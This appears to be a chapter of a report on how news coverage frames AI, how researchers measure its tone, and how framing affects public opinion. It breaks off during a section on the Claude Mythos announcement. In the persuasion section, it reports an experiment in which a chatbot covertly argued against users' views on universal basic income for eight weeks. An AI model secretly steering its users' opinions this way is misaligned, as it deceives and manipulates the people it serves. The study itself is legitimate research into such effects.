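News coverage of AI grew more critical between the mid-2010s and 2023, although North American newspapers seem to be more negative about other subjects than about AI. Americans also became more worried about AI in 2023, but the evidence doesn't show how much of that worry came from the press.

The experiments in earlier sections used texts that researchers had written or chosen. To find out what tone the press takes, researchers have to classify hundreds or thousands of articles, and the results depend heavily on the method they use.

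### How researchers measure tone

The oldest way to measure the tone of press coverage is to have people read each article and record, for example, whether it mentions a benefit or a risk. Human coders understand context, but they are slow and disagree about borderline cases.

Software can handle far more text than people can. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear together, and researchers then name each group. A sentiment score measures how positive or negative an article's words are.

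A simple sentiment score, which counts positive and negative words, can misrepresent whether a story is good news. "The program missed fewer deadly melanomas than tired doctors did" is good news about the mole program, but "missed", "deadly" and "tired" would all lower its score. "A powerful, efficient system will soon replace the hospital's dermatologists" would score well, though the news may be unwelcome to the dermatologists.

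In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) tried both methods on newspaper articles from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US, published in the two years before ChatGPT. Eleven coders found 1,588 articles that took some perspective on AI. The software sorted the text into 100 topics, and two of the researchers matched these to the coders' frames.

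| | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coverage using a "progress" frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Main position within that frame | For AI | Against AI |
| Share using an "economic consequences" frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Main position within that frame | For AI | Against AI |
| Journalists' share of voices | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Politicians' share of voices | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The two methods gave similar results for what the articles were about but different results for whether they were favorable. Zai and colleagues blame the software, which scored combinations of words without considering their context. It also identified speakers by searching for names, so it counted politicians whom an article only mentioned and missed most of the journalists, who rarely name themselves. The human results on tone are probably more accurate.

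Newer studies use language models, which can take context into account but have their own tendencies. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify the moral of each article in a large collection. Human raters found 96% of the resulting keywords from GPT-4o and 82% of those from Gemini at least moderately relevant. But the two models' lists of the ten most common keywords had an overlap score of only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical lists. An article can have several reasonable morals, so a result may depend on which one a model selects.

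### From business news to "impending danger"

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had coders read 399 articles published between 2009 and September 2018. Coverage was close to balanced by either of the paper's two counts. They report that 52.9% of articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 47.6% a risk. Their more detailed breakdown has 96 articles with only benefits, 89 with only risks, 99 with both and 115 with neither, which works out at 48.9% for benefits and 47.1% for risks.

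An article's subject made more difference. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Journalists were fairly specific about misuse, job losses and privacy, but vague about threats to human existence. The share of articles that discussed ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to analyze 3,098 articles published between 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They conclude that coverage became more critical over time. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Over half of all 3,098 articles mentioned biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or false information.

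Some of those references may not have been criticism. The software treated the word "privacy" as a sign of surveillance, so it could count an article praising a phone for protecting its owner's privacy as one about a risk. Nguyen and Hekman compared the software's frames and risk references with human readings of 210 articles and found good agreement, but they do not describe checking the sentiment scores this way.

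Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analyzed 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. After the release, media attention rose tenfold, and the articles linked AI more closely to dangers and risks.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023. The largest group, 37%, warned of "impending danger", as in "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Another 26% explained the technology or announced a new feature, 13% described helpful uses and 11% described failures or misuse. Roe and Perkins found little difference between left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers.

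Their sorting was not very precise. Their table lists no *Times* headlines about failures or misuse, yet one of their examples for that category is a *Times* headline about a chatbot that failed a French philosophy exam. Mistakes like this could easily affect comparisons between newspapers, but probably not the large gap between warnings and helpful uses.

### Why studies disagree about the tone

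Other researchers describe the coverage as more measured. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, finds mostly cautious reporting that focuses more on everyday uses than on speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil were more nuanced and critical between 2020 and 2023 than many people had assumed.

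These findings don't necessarily contradict the British headlines, since a headline can warn of catastrophe even when the article below it is calm. The British headlines also came from both tabloids and serious newspapers, during months when AI was suddenly a big story.

Researchers also mean different things by a positive tone. An article saying that AI could wipe out humanity is very negative about AI's effects but treats the technology as extraordinarily powerful, so one researcher might count it as criticism and another as hype.

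The measured share of negative coverage also depends on whether neutral articles are counted. In Roe and Perkins's data, 325 of the 671 headlines (48%) were about danger, failure or misuse. Leaving out the explanations, jokes, experiments and unclassified headlines would reduce the total to 414 and raise the negative share to 79%.

Tone also varies with whom journalists quote. According to *Disappointment or hype?*, articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. This doesn't prove that the companies made the articles more positive. Journalists may be more likely to rely on a company alone when covering a product launch, and launches tend to be cheerful subjects.

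### Is North America gloomy about AI, or about everything?

Even an accurate count of negative articles has to be compared with something. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they took 4,000 articles from the same search that were mainly about something else. The search had picked up some articles by accident, such as news about Air India.

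An estimated 33.1% of North American newspaper articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. North American newspapers were even more negative about other subjects, with 40.8% of those articles negative, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. The gap between North America and the other regions was 18 to 20 percentage points for AI and 16 to 26 points for other subjects.

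Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles were 15.1 points more likely to have a cautionary moral, such as one about risk or regulation. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for each article's sentiment. This adjustment may remove too much, because urging caution usually makes an article sound negative. The comparison with other news is better evidence that the negative tone isn't specific to AI.

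The result describes a few newspapers rather than whole countries. English-language newspapers in China, for example, reach only a small part of the Chinese public.

### The same danger in different newspapers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles reporting negative effects of AI in six countries, from January 2022 to October 2024, and to sort the effects into seven categories. The results show which dangers journalists emphasized. Economic and environmental harms, for example, appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Because the study looked only at harms, it can't show whether coverage was negative overall.

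In the US, the emphasis varied with politics:

| Danger mentioned | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often meant different things by algorithmic discrimination, so the bottom row does not necessarily mean that right-leaning outlets care more about the harm that left-leaning outlets describe. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of color, and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of color. Readers on each side could tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI, yet want opposite remedies.

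Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Newspapers that charge readers are therefore probably underrepresented in their sample.

### Does following the news change opinions?

None of these studies measured what readers believed. Even so, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a content analysis of 30 years of the *New York Times* as confirmation that changes in tone influence public sentiment. Chuan and colleagues were more careful, stating that they did not assume coverage had caused public opinion.

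Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring influence by questioning the same people twice. They used the March 2020 survey that had contained Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, and reached 1,205 of its 1,936 participants again that autumn. In March, participants said how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology. Brewer and colleagues then used these habits to predict later support for AI on the same scale from 0 to 4, adjusting for earlier support and for characteristics such as education and political party:

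later support = 0.48 × earlier support + 0.10 × technology news + other factors

Each step up in news use, such as from "a few times a month" to "a few times a week", predicted 0.10 points more support. People who followed technology news nearly every day therefore scored about 0.30 points, or 7.5% of the scale, higher than otherwise similar people who seldom followed it. Neither watching science fiction nor talking about technology predicted a significant difference in support on its own.

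Coverage in those months was mostly favorable. In the researchers' sample of 114 stories from major American outlets, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a source of danger. Brewer and colleagues therefore suggest that people's views moved toward the message they heard more often.

Another of their results makes this less convincing. When they allowed the effect of each habit to depend on the others, following technology news predicted no change in support (−0.01) among people who rarely watched science fiction or talked about technology. Among regular followers of technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for people who often watched science fiction and 2.30 for those who seldom did. The researchers suggest that the news made friendly fictional robots seem more plausible and menacing ones less so. But the combinations of habits explained less than 1% of the variation in support, so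 the pattern should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

People's views of AI also differed from what the news emphasized. When the researchers asked in March for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned dangers and 9% mentioned progress, whereas progress was more prominent than dangers in the news. Another 11% mentioned science fiction, including the Terminator.

The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded which outlets people followed or what those outlets had published about AI. People who follow technology news every day probably like technology, and could have grown more supportive of AI for other reasons, such as using it more. Adjusting for earlier support reduces this problem, but three survey questions can't capture every difference between enthusiasts and everyone else.

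Repeating the survey now could help show whether coverage affects opinion. If regular readers became more supportive when coverage was favorable and less supportive after it became critical, a general fondness for technology could not easily explain both changes.

### The jump in concern in 2023

The best-known trend in American opinion of AI comes from six surveys on whether its growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of all six.

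| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The changes since then are small enough to be due to chance.

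The 2021 question was worded differently. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. The similar results in 2021 and 2022 suggest that the wording made little difference, but a real change in opinion could have canceled out its effect. A wording change can't explain the jump in 2023, because the question stayed the same from December 2022 onward.

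Between August 2024 and June 2026, Americans' overall concern about AI rose by only one point, but the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%.

The press may have contributed to the jump, which overlaps with the surge of alarming coverage in early 2023. The size of the jump doesn't rule this out. If opinions follow a bell curve with a constant spread, a rise from 38% to 52% means the average moved by about 0.36 standard deviations. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, one alarming sentence moved support for AI by about 0.1 standard deviations. Months of coverage could plausibly do more, if the effects add up.

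But much else changed at the same time. Pew carried out its December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few people had used it. By the next survey, many more had tried a chatbot or watched a colleague or child use one. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month. People can form a low opinion of a chatbot from direct experience, without any influence from the press.

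Real events also worried people. In May 2023, the head of OpenAI urged American senators to regulate AI and warned of "significant harm". Even a neutral report of that testimony could alarm readers because of what he said. The amount of coverage also changed along with its tone, so people may have become more concerned because they were thinking about AI more often.

Public opinion can also shape coverage. Editors may publish more warnings because worried readers click on them. Readers also choose their newspapers. Suppose a calm newspaper and an alarming one each have 100 readers, 38 of them concerned about AI. If ten concerned readers of the calm newspaper swap places with ten unconcerned readers of the alarming one, the alarming newspaper will have 48 concerned readers and the calm one 28. A survey would then find a 20-point gap between them, even though nobody had changed their mind.

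Public opinion has stayed flat for the three years since 2023, which could help show whether press tone affects it, but only with news data from the same period. Piper and Pearman's articles end in September 2024 and Allaham and colleagues' end a month later, so neither collection can show whether the tone kept changing while opinion stayed flat.

### How to separate the causes

Researchers could recruit several thousand people who agree to have their news reading recorded, and question them every two months for a year or more. Human coders would rate the tone of the AI articles each person had seen, without knowing who had read them. The researchers could then compare each person's changes in opinion with changes in what they had read and done:

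change in concern = a × change in tone + b × change in number of articles + c × change in own use of AI + effect of that period + error

The period effect accounts for events that reach everybody, such as a new model or Senate testimony. If *a* is well above zero, people became more concerned when their own reading became more alarming relative to other people's in the same months. This would be much better evidence than two national trends rising together, but it would not be conclusive, because people who are growing worried may look for alarming articles.

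Random assignment would solve that problem. A news app could give one group of users calm versions of its AI stories for six months and another group alarming versions, with the same facts in both. Events and access to chatbots would be the same for everyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1, the study would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people per group

plus extra people to allow for dropouts.

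Brewer and colleagues' survey and the experiments with mock articles each used only part of these designs. Many news sites already have much of what a longer experiment would need, since they show different headlines to different readers to see which gets more clicks. They would also have to ask those readers what they think of AI.

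## How long do these effects last, and who is most affected?

A frame can still affect people's opinions weeks after they encounter it, but the effect tends to shrink, especially if they also hear the other side. It is much less clear which groups respond most to descriptions of AI.

Most framing experiments on AI don't measure how long effects last, because researchers ask for opinions minutes after participants read a single text. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) criticized framing research in general because most of it covers a single point in time, while political debates and campaigns unfold over longer periods.

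### From minutes to weeks

Some researchers have tested whether framing effects last by questioning the same people again later. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese reviewed such studies in *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) and report that in most of them, the effects outlasted the first exposure. How long the effects last depends heavily on whether people also encounter opposing frames.

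In one experiment, researchers measured opinions again after one day, one week and two weeks. The frame's effect faded surprisingly little, and it lasted longest among people with moderate political knowledge. Perhaps people who know very little about politics don't connect a news story to anything they will remember, while experts already have an opinion.

There is less evidence about effects over longer periods. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021) reports that studies that follow people over time are fairly common, but few explicitly focus on long-term influence.

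In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effects of a slanted description. They built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for several months. In one week, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. The chatbot gave some people a positive view of social media and others a balanced account of the pros and cons.

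The positive slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations in favor of social media. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101, about 60% of its original size. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the share that remained could easily be much lower or higher. The subject was social media rather than AI, but the slant was an ordinary emphasis frame.

### When people hear the other side

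*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 framing experiments on political subjects. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on behavior. The effects on opinion were also small in more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames.

The result for behavior matters to the hospital with the mole program because patients who read that the program is "wrong 10% of the time" might trust it less but still let it examine their moles.

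Hopeful and alarming texts about AI have mostly shifted general opinion by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, less than this average, even when participants read only one side. Bingaman and colleagues also gave one group both the hopeful and the alarming sentence, but each sentence alone had so little effect that there was hardly any for the other to cancel.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing messages tend to cancel out when people receive them together. When days or weeks separate the messages, most people give more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one has faded.

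Suppose a hopeful article raises a reader's trust in the mole program by 0.4 points, and an equally persuasive alarming article lowers it by 0.4 points. Someone who reads both on the same day ends up where they started. If three weeks pass between the articles and 60% of the first effect survives, the reader ends up slightly more suspicious than before:

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.16

A newspaper that publishes a hopeful article one month and an alarming one the next may be balanced over the year, but its readers' opinions may reflect whichever article they read last.

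### Is AI still a new subject?

Framing can influence people more when a subject is new to them and their existing views are weak. Suppose a reader's opinion is the average of everything they have read about AI, with each article scored from −100 (very alarming) to 100 (very hopeful). An article scored −80 would move someone who had read three neutral articles from 0 to −20, but would move someone who had read 99 only to −0.8. Real readers probably give recent and vivid articles more weight, but a new article still tends to move them less when they have already read a lot.

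Both conditions held fairly well in July 2023. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), which surveyed British adults that month, described the politics of AI as "pre-political". People knew little about AI's effects, and their preferences were uncertain.

AI in general is no longer new to Americans. In the Annenberg survey in early 2026, most said they had used it in the past month. It is harder to tell whether their views are still weak. The flat trend in Pew's surveys since 2023 could mean that people have made up their minds, or that many have changed their minds in opposite directions, which would also keep the national average flat. Many Americans also still choose the middle answer.

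Few patients have heard of the hospital's mole program, so its press officer can influence their view of it more easily than their view of AI in general. This may be why Morabito and colleagues' product pages changed people's expectations of a chatbot much more than a sentence about AI in general changed support for AI.

Small effects in recent experiments may mean that people absorbed a frame before the experiment began, as with human-like language, rather than that they have become resistant to it. Political scientists call this earlier exposure pretreatment.

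### Do small slants add up?

People read about AI repeatedly, so even a tiny effect could matter if it accumulated. Lecheler and Keer describe a standing objection that one-shot experiments ignore how frames build up over time.

Suppose a person reads one slanted article a week. Each shifts their opinion by e, and a share r of any shift survives from one week to the next. After n articles, the total shift is

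total = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If 60% of an effect survives three weeks and it fades at a steady rate, about 84% of it remains from one week to the next. Eight weekly articles would then shift opinion about 4.8 times as much as one article, and no number of weekly articles could shift it more than about 6.4 times as much. A slant that moves opinion by 1% of the scale could therefore move it by nearly 5% in two months. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the eighth article is as persuasive as the first.

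Velez and colleagues' main experiment is the best recent evidence on whether slight persuasion adds up in practice. After participants had used a chatbot for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

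| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words each time it came up | 212 words |
| When the researchers measured opinion | At the end of the eight weeks | Right after the conversation |

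The one-point shift is not distinguishable from zero. The shift on the full opinion scale, a more sensitive measure that combines three questions, was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test.

The covert group rarely encountered the argument. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of them, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. To estimate the effect on people who did see the argument, the researchers divided the overall effect by the difference that being in the covert group made to the chance of seeing it, which was 51 percentage points:

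0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. A passing mention in a conversation about household budgets is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

In the experiment, there was little sign that persuasion built up over time. In weekly surveys, the covert group's opinions never differed detectably from those of people using the ordinary chatbot. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

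Part of the reason may be that the effect faded over time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an occasion for the subject to come up in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. People's own behavior determined who was in these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Timing also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect soon afterward. If that effect faded as fast as the effect of slant on social media, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22 standard deviations in three weeks, which is still more than six times the covert effect.

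Newspaper readers, like these chatbot users, can ignore a subject or never come across it, so a slanted description of AI won't reach all of them. Experiments that pay people to read an article about AI's dangers measure its effect on readers, but its effect on the public also depends on how many people read it. If an article moves its readers by 5% of the scale but only one adult in ten reads it, average opinion moves by 0.5% of the scale.

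But the experiment is only an indirect test. The chatbot argued about an economic policy, whereas a newspaper that says a model "thinks" is not arguing for anything. People in the covert group also had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, while someone who follows the news may see AI described several times a day. So although the experiment is good evidence that occasional hints do little, it is weak evidence about the effects of years of daily exposure.

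Some participants also noticed the slant. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it (each by about 0.12 standard deviations). Readers who notice that a newspaper is slanted might react the same way.

### Different views or different reactions?

People who know AI well often think differently about it from people who don't, but they may be just as easy to influence. To test this, frequent users of AI and people who have never used it could each read one of two descriptions of the mole program, then rate their trust in it out of 7.

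| Group | "Right 90% of the time" | "Wrong 10% of the time" | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used AI | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Frequent users, first possibility | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Frequent users, second possibility | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |

Frequent users could trust the program more than other people do, whether or not the wording affects them less. A survey that asks everyone the same question can show the difference in trust, but researchers have to vary the wording within each group to find out whether it affects the groups differently.

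Haslberger and colleagues' experiment shows that using AI can change people's views. They recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used their accounts. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the rest to work without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage.

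Those encouraged to use ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or had more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses. They were no more worried about losing their jobs. The researchers had predicted the opposite on all of these points, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the results.

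Because people were assigned to groups at random, the difference cannot be due to enthusiasts being more likely to try the technology. But nobody in this experiment read a frame, so the results cannot show whether experience makes people less responsive to framing. The researchers also asked for opinions right after the tasks, when a helpful answer from ChatGPT was fresh in people's minds. In the studies of chatbots and travel bots, the first description people read sometimes still affected their ratings after they had used the bot, so experience does not always cancel the effect of a frame.

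Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's British experiment on AI labels comes closer to testing whether knowledge protects people, because the researchers randomly assigned both the label and a short explanation of generative AI, which seemed to weaken the label's effect. However, a short explanation gives people much less knowledge than experts have, and even AI researchers gave very different forecasts when the survey questions changed.

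### Prior attitudes and the source of the message

People's existing opinion of the speaker may matter more than their knowledge of AI. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest asked whether a government can convince citizens that one of its AI projects is trustworthy. In two survey experiments, they told people about safeguards such as legal compliance, limits on data gathering and human oversight.

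They present the results as evidence that such communication has limits. They list existing trust, privacy concerns and knowledge of IT among the possible reasons for a gap between what governments do and what citizens perceive. Someone who distrusts the government has a good reason to doubt its description of its own project, so a weak response to the message is not necessarily stubbornness.

Velez and colleagues' results also suggest that no one group is consistently easy to persuade. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. Covert persuasion moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 versus 0.022), perhaps because it was easier for the chatbot to slip in arguments for basic income than against it. How strongly people felt beforehand made no difference to the covert effect. The open conversation may have had less effect on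 people with stronger views, but that result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

### Party, education and gender

Haslberger and colleagues found few clear differences between groups in how using ChatGPT affected views of AI. The effects seemed stronger among university graduates, but the difference could be chance. Using ChatGPT made men 10 points more likely to say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 1 point for women, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

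The researchers see the small differences by gender and education as a sign that AI was not yet heavily politicized, but they studied only one country, in 2023. Trump's renaming of AI may have made Americans' reactions more partisan since then.

A study can easily miss differences in how strongly people are affected. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert persuasion had nearly three times as much effect on people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand as on those who had not (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations). But if both groups were equally affected, chance would still produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time.

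Comparing a frame's effect in two groups takes far more people than measuring its overall effect. If the groups are the same size, each group's estimate uses only half the participants, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. This makes the margin of error for the difference twice the margin for the overall effect, so detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. An experiment that needs 3,140 people to detect an overall effect of d = 0.1 would need about 12,560 to detect a difference of 0.1 between the effects on Republicans and Democrats.

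## How should labs, researchers and journalists describe capabilities and risks?

Anyone who wants to inform the public about an AI system should state what it did, under what conditions, how often it failed and who tested it. Experiments support only part of this advice, and mostly indirectly, because they usually measure how much a text changes readers' opinions rather than whether it leaves them better informed.

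### Persuading and informing

A writer trying to persuade readers may choose a different framing from one trying to help them reach a calibrated judgment, even when every sentence in both versions is true. A judgment is calibrated when its confidence matches the evidence.

Suppose a hospital tries out two leaflets about its mole program, which is right 90% of the time, and asks readers to guess its accuracy. Everyone who reads the first leaflet guesses 97%. Readers of the second guess 88% on average. A salesperson would choose the first leaflet, and a doctor might choose the second because 88% is closer to the truth. But if half the second group guessed 76% and the other half 100%, their guesses were off by 14 and 10 points, or 12 on average, compared with 7 for the first leaflet. An informer therefore needs to measure each reader's error:

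average error = average of |reader's guess − true figure|

Organizations that test messages about AI seldom report anything like this.

### What the FrameWorks Institute tested

The most detailed public example of such testing is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on wording. The research involved 8,255 people in the US. Of these, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments, and the rest gave interviews, joined focus groups or answered a pilot survey.

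In the experiments, each person read one of 32 short messages, or none, and then rated how much they agreed with statements about AI. Some messages defined AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and some of these added that it lacks human awareness. Others used metaphors, such as AI "echoing" or "amplifying" society's biases, or appealed to fairness, rights or justice. The table shows some of the effects that the FrameWorks Institute published in support of its advice.

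| Message | Belief | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0% and −3.2% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

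These are small effects on questions close to what people had just read. Readers of the "garbage in, garbage out" messages, for example, learned that biased data lead to biased results, so their answers partly measure whether they understood the text. Some of the published effects were significant only at a looser standard (p < 0.10). With 32 messages and five sets of questions, the institute could make at least 160 comparisons, and about eight of those would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The institute does not describe any correction for this.

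The evidence for the definitions is weaker. In the pilot survey, 250 people answered questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the same questions again. Their answers improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But the survey had no control group that answered twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

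The experiments also predate the report. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so many participants answered before or soon after ChatGPT's release. A definition that helped people who had never used a chatbot might not help daily users much.

### Which goals does the advice assume?

Some beliefs that the FrameWorks Institute tried to change are simply wrong, such as the idea that AI results are always accurate. Correcting them helps both to inform and to persuade people. But the institute also considers a definition successful when it pushes people's "existential fears" into the background so that they can concentrate on social justice and regulation.

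Whether AI threatens humanity is disputed. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. A definition that makes people stop thinking about this danger changes their judgment but does not necessarily make it more accurate.

The institute also wants to build support for regulation. It asked participants about policies such as letting citizens sue companies for harm and requiring audits of training data, but the results it published to support its advice cover only beliefs. Advocates therefore can't tell from these results whether the messages increase support for any policy.

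One of the recommended messages seems to contain an error. According to the message, health insurers' software treats low past spending as a sign of high risk, and so denies Black patients extra care. But in the best-known American case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019, the software treated low spending as a sign of low need, and so gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Both versions support the same conclusion about unfair treatment, which may be why a test of persuasion would not reveal the mistake.

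The institute states its aims openly, so none of this makes it deceptive. Its earlier *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) describes the public's assumptions as an obstacle for social activists. In August 2026, the institute turned the advice into a toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*. But unlike the campaigners, the people who read their leaflets may not know the purpose of the wording.

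Other persuaders might choose similar leaflets for different reasons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends mobilizing the public around everyday concerns, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, because this could create political demand for measures against AI risks. A reader of a leaflet about jobs can't tell whether its writer considers jobs the main danger or the most effective way to win support.

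### Fitting a message to people's values

Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that facts alone rarely persuade skeptics. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication*, he advises communicators to build a message around the audience's values instead of their own. His example is American conservatives who talk about "energy independence" instead of climate change, which he says leads to the same policies.

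This advice can help someone who wants to inform people. People have limited time, and facts are more useful to them when connected to something they care about. For example, the hospital could tell a city council what the mole program costs and tell patients whether a doctor checks each result.

Different reasons don't always support the same policy. Energy independence is a reason to support a new coal mine, but climate change is a reason to oppose it. A voter who supports AI regulation because of biased hiring software may see no need to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. An advocate who wins people's support with one reason and uses that support for another purpose has misled them about what they were agreeing to.

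Value-matched messages can become manipulation. Scheufele himself warns that AI can now tailor wording to each person in real time, and that commercial or political use of this "becomes very dark, very quickly". One test is whether the message would still work if the audience knew why the writer chose it and what it left out. The hospital's two messages pass if councillors and patients could read each other's without feeling tricked, but not if the hospital hides the missed melanomas from patients because it expects them to refuse the program.

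Scheufele also criticizes governments for stressing losses during the Covid-19 pandemic, which he calls the opposite of what social science recommends. The evidence on goal framing doesn't support that much confidence, since Kühberger found no consistent advantage for either gains or losses. He also thinks scientists should explain how they produce, test and revise their findings, and avoid presenting any single finding as certain. This recommendation, also drawn from the pandemic, better suits people who aim to inform.

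### An announcement, three headlines and a review

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave about 50 organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread.

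News outlets used very different headlines for the same model:

- Two days later, the title of a television segment was PBS News Hour's *Anthropic's new AI model raises fears about high-tech risks* (2026).
- In May, a trade magazine reprinted a Reuters analysis as Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).
- In June, when Anthropic released a related model with safeguards, the headline by Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, described a general-purpose model as a hacking tool.

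Two days after that release, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review separates two abilities that a hacker needs: finding a flaw and exploiting it. The table compares what readers learn from each source.

| Fact | Announcement | The three headlines | Epoch AI's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding versus exploiting | A leap in both | Not separated | Large jump in exploiting, unclear gain in finding |
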